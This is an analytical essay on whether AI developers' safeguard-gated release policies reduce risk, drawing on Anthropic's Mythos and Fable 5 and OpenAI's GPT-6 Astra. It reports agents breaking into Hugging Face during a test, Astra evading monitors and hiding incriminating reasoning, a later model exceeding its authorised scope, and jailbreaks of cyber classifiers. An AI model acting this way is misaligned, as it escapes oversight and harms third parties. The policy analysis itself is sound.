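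For novel weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more, Anthropic's own plan falls short of its recommendations. The threshold is a model that can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that even such teams be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, and that developers guard the weights at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For its own models, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering a wider range of uses, along with advice to policymakers. Unlike the plan for known weapons, this one does not include a statement that the company expects to meet the recommendation.

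The decision to release a model now rests on a broader judgement of whether the benefits justify the risk left after safeguards. Anthropic must analyse that risk and explain its judgement in a Risk Report published every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model between reports. Anthropic describes the reports as quantifying risk, but its policy sets no limit on that risk. The company could therefore release a model whose safeguards fall short of its own recommendations if it thought the benefits were large enough, or withhold one whose safeguards met them.

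OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company can argue that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. The framework leaves staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what result it must reach. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the 2025 text clearly better than its predecessor but said that its sections on safeguards generally specified no level of assurance, so the text wasn't much of a commitment.

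That objection is fair about numbers. OpenAI gives examples of useful evidence, such as the resources a red team needs to break a safeguard and the time it takes to patch a known jailbreak, but two people could agree on all these results and still disagree about whether they were good enough.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when staff find that a model has reached one, they develop safeguards and write a safety case arguing that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. General release follows only after an internal governance body judges the safety case adequate. This framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk either. Outsiders may see little of the evidence, as Stein-Perlman found with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

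Anthropic and OpenAI give more detail about who decides and who can check:

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Role of the board | Normally learns of the decision after approval | Oversees decisions through a committee and may reverse them |
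| Outside review | Compulsory if a Risk Report covers models past the threshold for automating AI research and omits important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it | Outside tests of safeguards if OpenAI thinks the release warrants them and good testers are available |
| What the public sees | A Risk Report that discloses where the company has removed material | Test results, safeguards and reasons for the decision, possibly in summary |
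| Limit on remaining risk | No figure | No figure |

In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Under the policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. But they cannot veto the decision, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, which can be after the decision is made. A separate yearly outside review checks only whether the company followed its own procedures.

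OpenAI's advisers have no veto either. The chief executive can decide without them and is expressly responsible under the framework for accepting any remaining risk. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws and includes a section on deciding whether to accept a systemic risk. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

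### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that a separate, unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities, the level above High. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

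OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 18 August the company announced in a post that it would change the framework, which Axios covered in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the company had already made. For two weeks it had paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, and it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It now required stronger barriers between models and the internet, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If staff could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, they were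 expected to stop the activity.

These measures mostly address a model that acts without permission inside the company, as happened at Hugging Face. They do less to stop a customer who uses a jailbreak. To reduce that risk, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and set stricter limits on accounts it considered risky.

In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The post linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which contains no standard for Critical models, so outsiders could not compare OpenAI's verdict with a standard in the framework. OpenAI could reply that it had specified tougher requirements in practice and had held back work that did not meet them, but it had continued some Astra training at a smaller scale.

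The published evidence largely compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so the share that got past the model's refusals fell almost fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. This is a real improvement, but the refusal rate differs from the removed share, e, because an attacker can try again after a refusal and other layers may stop a request that the model accepts. The improvement also doesn't show that the release adds little risk, because the newer model can do more damage.

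When OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged its protections sufficient as a whole even though one had weakened in this respect. At first, it limited advanced cybersecurity work with the model to a small group of testers.

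By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and a review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee them. More checkpoints give the company more chances to stop a dangerous model, but at each one it must still decide how much protection is enough.

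### Is a safeguard a licence to release?

OpenAI's central rule is that it won't deploy a model with High abilities until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Read strictly, this makes adequate safeguards necessary for release but not sufficient. OpenAI could find the safeguards adequate and still withhold the model because it was unsure of its tests or thought even a small chance of catastrophe was too much.

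The procedure leaves little room for that. If the Safety Advisory Group is confident in the safeguards, it recommends deployment. Otherwise, it can ask for more evidence or propose changes that would make the release acceptable, and it should keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Its listed options don't include recommending against release outright, although the chief executive can still refuse. Astra launched two days after OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient, so in practice adequate safeguards were enough for that model to be released.

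OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. This shows that having a set of safeguards does not guarantee release, but it does not show whether OpenAI would withhold a model that had met the standards. A better test would be a model that passed every safeguard review and stayed unreleased because releasing it was still riskier than withholding it. OpenAI's framework has no step that requires comparing these two risks, though the Safety Advisory Group does consider part of the comparison, the risk from other companies' models.

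The word "licence" is also misleading because an AI developer working under its own framework can write the test, mark it and change the pass mark, which someone who needs a driving licence cannot do. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, although some changes only clarified the wording and others strengthened oversight.

Anthropic's 2025 policy made permission to release a model depend directly on whether safeguards kept risk at an acceptable level. Under its current policy, a release also has to seem worthwhile after the company considers the benefits, but weak safeguards do not automatically rule it out. This change gives the company an opportunity to consider whether withholding a model would be better, but it also makes it easier to release one that the old policy would have stopped.

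### Rules as a reason to build safeguards

Anthropic argues that making release conditional on safeguards gets the safeguards built, in answer to the charge that conditional rules encourage dangerous releases. The company counts this "forcing function" among the past successes of its policy. Safety work needs effort from many teams and can conflict with commercial priorities, so without a deadline other work tends to come first. If a launch depends on a working classifier, the people who want to launch have a reason to get the classifier built. Consistent with this, Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards as plans in October 2024 and had them running by May 2025, though it may also have built them for other reasons, such as fear of scandal or regulation.

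The strength of the reply depends on what the developer would have done without the rule. Suppose the developer would certainly have released the model with weak safeguards that removed half of the added risk, A. A rule that made it wait until the safeguards removed 90 per cent would cut the remaining added risk from 0.5A to 0.1A. If the developer would otherwise have withheld the model, the same rule would raise the added risk from zero to 0.1A, even though it would still produce better safeguards.

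The reply is also stronger when safeguards are a firm condition of release than when they are only a goal. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By April it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A company can reach goals like these without delaying a release. A rule that blocks release until the safeguards are ready puts more pressure on the company to finish them, but also on the people who must decide whether they are good enough.

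## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5: withheld, then released behind classifiers

Anthropic never announced that it was withholding Claude Opus 4, so that release provides little evidence about premise 2, the claim that the developer would have withheld a model that lacked safeguards. In 2026, however, the company did withhold Claude Mythos Preview. It then built new safeguards and, nine weeks after announcing that model, released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Within three days of that release, the US government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards.

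### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at attacking software. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

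Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the company was being so careful because Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

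Outside evidence matters because a company can win attention by calling its own product dangerous. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the model was a step up from earlier ones and improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison supported the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, the long test report that accompanies a new model, without also selling the model.

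Anthropic wrote in April that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class" models at scale, but first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on an upcoming model in its less capable Opus line. Unlike Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both had classifiers that blocked some cyber requests.

Meanwhile, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the limited release, which had started with roughly 50. Each had to meet security requirements first. The baseline for premise 4 therefore includes the risk that an employee at one of about 200 organisations would misuse the model or that an intruder would gain access through one of them.

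### One model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, which had the same weights but no cyber safeguards, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) noted that the wide release came months after the company warned about what Mythos could do. The headline was a little misleading, because Fable 5 still had the cyber capabilities and the safeguards restricted users' access to them.

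In one test, Anthropic gave its models known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked them to write code exploiting those crashes. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a fully working attack in 88.4 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8, which anyone could already use. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so these are not success rates against real users, but they give an idea of what a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 might unlock.

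AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and judged that the model could attack small company networks with weak security once it was already inside them. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos 5 failed to complete two of the three simulations. The independent evidence therefore supports the claim that the unguarded model would help attackers, which is a moderate form of premise 1. AISI did not show that the model could defeat a well-defended target.

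Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers. Anthropic listed three subjects for them in its launch post:

- Cybersecurity, where the classifiers should stop the model from writing attack code and from carrying out the other steps of a break-in.
- Biology and chemistry, where they initially blocked most requests, including many harmless ones.
- Distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model, possibly one without safeguards.

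Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains how the cyber classifiers work. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model that evaluates the conversation, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the exchange is blocked. Anthropic trained this system on examples of harmful exchanges and then on attacks that its own automated attackers devised. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which Claude acts by itself, because it considered these the route to widespread abuse.

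When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is notified. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions had no such fallback. The fallback makes strict classifiers easier to tolerate, because a customer whose harmless question is blocked still gets an answer from a capable model. An attacker who fails to get past the classifiers gets roughly the help he could have had before Fable 5 existed.

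Anthropic made the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose, wider than in any earlier launch. Anthropic later explained that it wanted to let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find, while blocking it from finding those that normally only top experts find. In practice it also blocked a large share of the easier work, so that a jailbreak could unlock some blocked requests without unlocking anything dangerous.

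The company also began to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This lets staff compare requests and spot attacks spread over many of them. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it.

A further safeguard targeted people who used Fable 5 to develop rival AI systems. At launch, it made the model less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026) wrote the next day that he believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

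### The evidence at launch

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". It reported that an external bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

The System Card makes this result look less impressive. Anthropic estimated the hours from the public contest's approximately 100,000 attempts, which works out to roughly half a minute per attempt. Contestants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5 itself. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on one of the simpler tasks. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants in both contests could not automate their attacks heavily or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

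AISI, which tested the final launch version of the cyber safeguards, made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to give single answers to offensive cyber questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. AISI called these interim results from a compressed period and warned against judging the safeguards' strength by how long its testers had needed. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

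Other tests fell between these two results:

| Tester | What it attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5, on short cyber tasks, with up to 400 turns and the ability to rewind | Completed 5 per cent of tasks, against 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's | One jailbreak that led to a Firefox attack, after five days spent adapting it to the launch safeguards; no universal jailbreak |
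| 10a Labs | Mostly the same | No success in about 20 hours on a ransomware task |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5, with single harmful requests and 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful answers |

The unnamed partner's perfect score and AISI's quick success are compatible because the partner used techniques anyone could look up, whereas AISI's specialists developed their own. Together, the results suggest that Fable 5's safeguards stopped casual attackers almost completely and delayed experts by hours or days, at least on single answers.

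Anthropic didn't promise much more than that. It expected the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and it hoped that jailbreaks would take enough time and resources for it to catch them before anyone used them on a large scale. Participants had quickly defeated the classifier it put online as a public challenge in February 2025, which was a reason for caution.

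All these tests concern cyber attacks. On biology, Anthropic mostly offered a judgement. It concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models had. It also concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if released without safeguards. It judged that releasing Fable 5 with the new biology safeguards was significantly less risky than releasing it without them.

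Premise 4 requires a different comparison, between a guarded release and no release. Anthropic came closer to that comparison when it wrote that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons was low but higher than for any previous model. But this doesn't establish premise 4, because the company was describing the risk from both developing and deploying the model. Anthropic thought a determined and capable state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unguarded model, for instance by stealing its weights. Much of that danger would have remained if Anthropic had never released Fable 5.

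### Amazon's report and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner through its cloud business, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report, and on 12 June it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the directive.

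The public record covers these decisions more fully than the reasons for them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government cited national security, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress" after weeks of negotiation. *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*, a blog post by the software vendor Paubox, quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither statement explains how dangerous the government thought the jailbreak was.

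The directive's scope suggests that the jailbreak may not have been the only concern. Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards to break, so the Fable 5 jailbreak gave no obvious new reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. But officials may simply have wanted to stop foreign access to the underlying model until they understood the problem.

This account of the jailbreak's severity comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from calling it minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, then tested other models on the same tasks. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only reached into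 the safety margin and had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift. The comparison is easy to check in principle, since most of the models were on sale. But Anthropic's tests covered the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and they do not show what a hostile expert might have achieved with Fable 5 by using the same technique on harder targets or by spending a few months improving it.

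The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* repeats these findings but cites Anthropic as its source, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Anthropic also writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's support would be valuable because it has no product to sell, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

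To get the model back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and that the few answers it lets through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic also started drafting a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, after spending more than two weeks working through that question with the government.

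### Too soon or too strict

The government's directive was the most forceful objection to the release, whatever the exact reasons for it. Some people in the security industry also preferred the earlier, limited release. Mike Britton, chief information officer of the security company Abnormal AI, told ITPro for *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that giving Mythos to vetted organisations was the right approach for such a capable model, because it improved security without creating new risks. He did not say that Anthropic should have withheld Fable 5, but his reasoning implies that a general release needs a justification that Glasswing did not need.

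Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Critics of the timing could say Anthropic hurried to sell a dangerous model while AISI was still making progress against it. Anthropic could answer that it handled the hurry correctly by blocking too much at first and leaving the finer distinctions for later.

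Most customer complaints were about the blocking. The Decoder reports that users had found Fable 5 too restrictive even before the suspension, and the new classifier made this worse by catching more harmless coding and debugging. According to Paubox, some security professionals said the safeguards were stopping routine defensive work. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the System Card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that sent users to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad, though he also thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model available.

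These complaints matter for safety because Anthropic had a commercial reason to act on them. It loosened the safeguards in several steps:

- On 7 August it changed the biology classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) puts the reduction in biology fallbacks at about 85 per cent, mostly on everyday questions such as what a lab result means.
- On 1 September it released the next version, again in two forms, which its *System Card* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that the new cyber safeguards blocked 60 per cent fewer harmless requests.
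- With the same release, it let eligible customers go back to having none of their data kept, until a new system was ready that would monitor data stored on the customer's side.
- On 6 October it opened a wider programme through which security teams could apply for models with fewer blocks, at one of three levels of access.

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the August change a careful bet. Some of the loosening probably reduced safety very little, such as when the classifier stopped mistaking a patient's blood test for weapons research. But the 60 per cent figure also partly reflects a change in what Anthropic wanted to block, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities as long as it does not write attacks that use them. Narrowing the ban also lowers the count of wrongly blocked requests, but unlike making the classifier more accurate, it gives attackers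 more help.

The safeguards that justify a release may therefore differ from the ones that protect the public six months later. A developer could release a model with a very wide safety margin, then narrow it whenever customers complained. Anthropic could fairly reply that its classifiers had improved and that other companies' models had caught up, so blocking the same requests prevented less harm.

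### The case and the break-even condition

The break-even condition implies that safeguards that make release certain increase expected risk if p0 < 1 − e, where p0 is the chance that the developer would release the model without safeguards and e is the share of the added risk that the safeguards remove.

Mythos Preview is unusually good evidence that p0 can be low. Anthropic could have sold the model to the public, but said it would not do so without new safeguards, and it kept to that. In the questions and answers on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later version, Anthropic says it developed the Fable models, with their safeguards, to release Mythos-level abilities more broadly. It is hard to believe that Anthropic would have given Mythos 5 a general release on 9 June without cyber classifiers.

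Anthropic's rules did not require it to wait, though. Its separate framework for cyber risk has two tiers, and the company placed Mythos 5 in the lower one, for models that still need human help to carry out large operations. It chose to add the new cyber safeguards because the model had done so well in tests. This voluntary decision shows restraint, but the company could have reversed it without breaking a rule. It had an incentive to do so, since it was preparing for a possible stock market listing at the time, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

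Anthropic withheld the model for nine weeks while waiting for safeguards it expected to have soon, which also cannot show what it would have done over a year. Suppose the safeguards had proved impossible to build, and Anthropic had withheld the model for ten months, then released it unguarded because rivals were selling something similar. The public would have been exposed to an unguarded model for two months of the year. If the added risk is the same every month, releasing a guarded model for the whole year is safer only if the safeguards remove more than five sixths of that risk. If rivals catch up during the year, the late unguarded release adds less risk, so the safeguards have to remove an even larger share.

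Another possibility is that, without the new safeguards, Anthropic would have released the model behind the ones it already had for Opus 4.8. In that case the new safeguards were clearly an improvement, since Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57 per cent of its tasks against the old ones and 5 per cent against the new. People who think this was the likely alternative can cite the same release as a success for safeguards.

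The tests behind that last figure measure how often the safeguards worked, not how much harm got through. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 could usually do, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not a lack of ability. The figure therefore doesn't show that e, the share of the added risk that the safeguards removed, was 95 per cent, which would mean they backfired only if p0 was below 5 per cent. The value of e also depends on who the dangerous users are. If skilled attackers account for half of the added risk and the safeguards stop everyone except them, e is only 50 per cent, and the safeguards backfired if p0 was below 50 per cent.

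Amazon's report confirms premise 3, that users can break the safeguards, which Anthropic had already conceded. It also leaves the value of e unsettled. If the company's comparison with weaker models is right, this jailbreak added hardly any risk. But researchers found it, and the government soon knew about it. Someone planning a crime would have kept a worse jailbreak secret, and the first sign of it might have been an attack.

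The suspension showed that a developer can switch off a model it hosts on the day a problem comes to light, which limits how long a known jailbreak stays useful. But Anthropic considered this jailbreak minor and switched the model off because the government had ordered it to restrict access, so we can't infer how quickly it would have acted on its own. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to fix software.

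The end of the suspension looks much like the original release. The government blocked access to the model, then restored it after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. Officials could have restricted a model with Mythos 5's abilities to vetted users, but they decided against this partly because the classifier had improved. Guest and colleagues had warned that regulators can enter the dangerous valley too. Whether this one did depends on how much of the risk the new classifier removed, which we can't tell from the 99 per cent figure because it covers only one technique.

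## Whether developers would otherwise withhold their models

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks, so a developer can withhold a valuable model. The main reply to premise 2 is that this case was exceptional, and that a developer without good safeguards would usually release its model anyway. If so, the chance of release without safeguards (p0) is close to 1, so safeguards can't raise it much and can do little harm that way.

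### The pressure to release

Developers pay for training long before they can sell the result, and a finished model earns little while it stays inside the company. Investors want a return, and Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing when it released Claude Fable 5. Precautions also cost money. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs uses roughly 20 per cent more computing power.

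Competition gives developers a reason not to delay releases. Steven Adler, who used to lead the testing of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, argues in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) that a company puts itself at a competitive disadvantage if it delays a release to test more carefully, because a less cautious rival may overtake it. He adds that a handful of labs can often match a new system within months. A developer that withholds its model for those months loses the time when it would have had the market to itself.

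When Adler wrote, in May 2025, no US federal or state law required developers to meet a standard of safety testing or to withhold a dangerous model. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have made the richest developers write safety plans and face possible liability for a catastrophe. The directive against Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that the US government could intervene, but it came after the release and applied to one company's models.

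InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, covers a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI said it had suspended training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind. A company that has just slowed down has an obvious interest in rules that slow its rivals, but OpenAI did pause, so it could tolerate the disadvantage for a while. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident.

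Some critics reject the appeal to competition altogether. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations use a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk than the public has agreed to. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where elected representatives and regulators helped set safety thresholds even during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed methods for deciding how much risk from a technology is acceptable, and suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life.

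Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI and don't measure how companies decide on releases, but the history they recount suggests that p0 can change. If a developer would release a dangerous model because nobody stops it and rivals would do the same, different rules could lower p0, which would make safeguards more likely to backfire.

### Models that developers held back

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019. According to the technology news site Techzine, OpenAI considered the full model too dangerous to release because people might use it to produce misinformation. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and made the full model available that November. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was OpenAI's research director and a co-author of the GPT-2 paper.

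Anyone could then download the model's weights, so OpenAI couldn't filter or monitor how people used it. The company had withheld a model and then released it without safeguards, as we would expect if the reply is right. But GPT-2 turned out to be weak, and Techzine calls the idea that it was anything more than a toy "laughable". The case therefore shows that OpenAI would delay a release on a suspicion of danger, but not how long it would have waited if the danger had been real.

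The danger was much better established for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had decided only the night before, after several days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. Axios reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research tasks were still on hold later in August.

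Further tests removed most of the doubt. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a single file. The model also went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks by the time it rated the model Critical on 1 September.

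Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme got it at first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers would follow "in the coming days". The strongest cyber functions were initially reserved for testers, but OpenAI planned to open them to more defenders later.

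Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the start of the release. OpenAI gave up some revenue, tightened its controls and then sold the model, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5. OpenAI's framework barred it from releasing a Critical model without adequate safeguards, so p0 was zero under the framework. But it already had the safeguards used for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and nothing it published indicates whether it would have released the new model with those if the stronger ones had taken a year to build.

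OpenAI has held back one later model for longer. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had still not released the model in November.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the successor to GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that a leading developer will give up a planned launch, but weak evidence that one would do so because of misuse risk. The problem was the model's own behaviour, which would also have bothered honest customers, since few businesses want an agent that goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it could still compete with its rivals without the new model.

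### Promises that depend on rivals

A promise to withhold dangerous models should make p0 low if the developer keeps it. Anthropic made the clearest such promise, pledging to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

The new text argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong protections. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic says that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that more responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single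 company could slow down without regulation.

Anthropic had a second reason for the change, which GovAI describes in its analysis. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A strict promise never to release a dangerous model without safeguards can therefore fail even if the developer keeps it, because the developer becomes slower to conclude that a model is dangerous.

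Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers consider the change a breach of Anthropic's commitments, and that some now think safety promises from AI companies are worthless. In the company's defence, the policy had always allowed revisions and included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Critics answer that the promise read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have stated the condition in it from the start.

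For estimating p0, it matters more that the promise predicted Anthropic's behaviour badly. Six weeks after dropping it, the company withheld Mythos Preview anyway.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is also stronger against pausing development than against withholding a finished model. A company that stops training falls behind in research, while one that withholds a model can keep using it in-house, including for safety research, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The company that withholds still loses sales, and so some of the money for its next model, but it falls behind more slowly than if it had stopped training.

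Both Anthropic and OpenAI now make some of their commitments depend on what other developers do. Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". When Anthropic first made the change, Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

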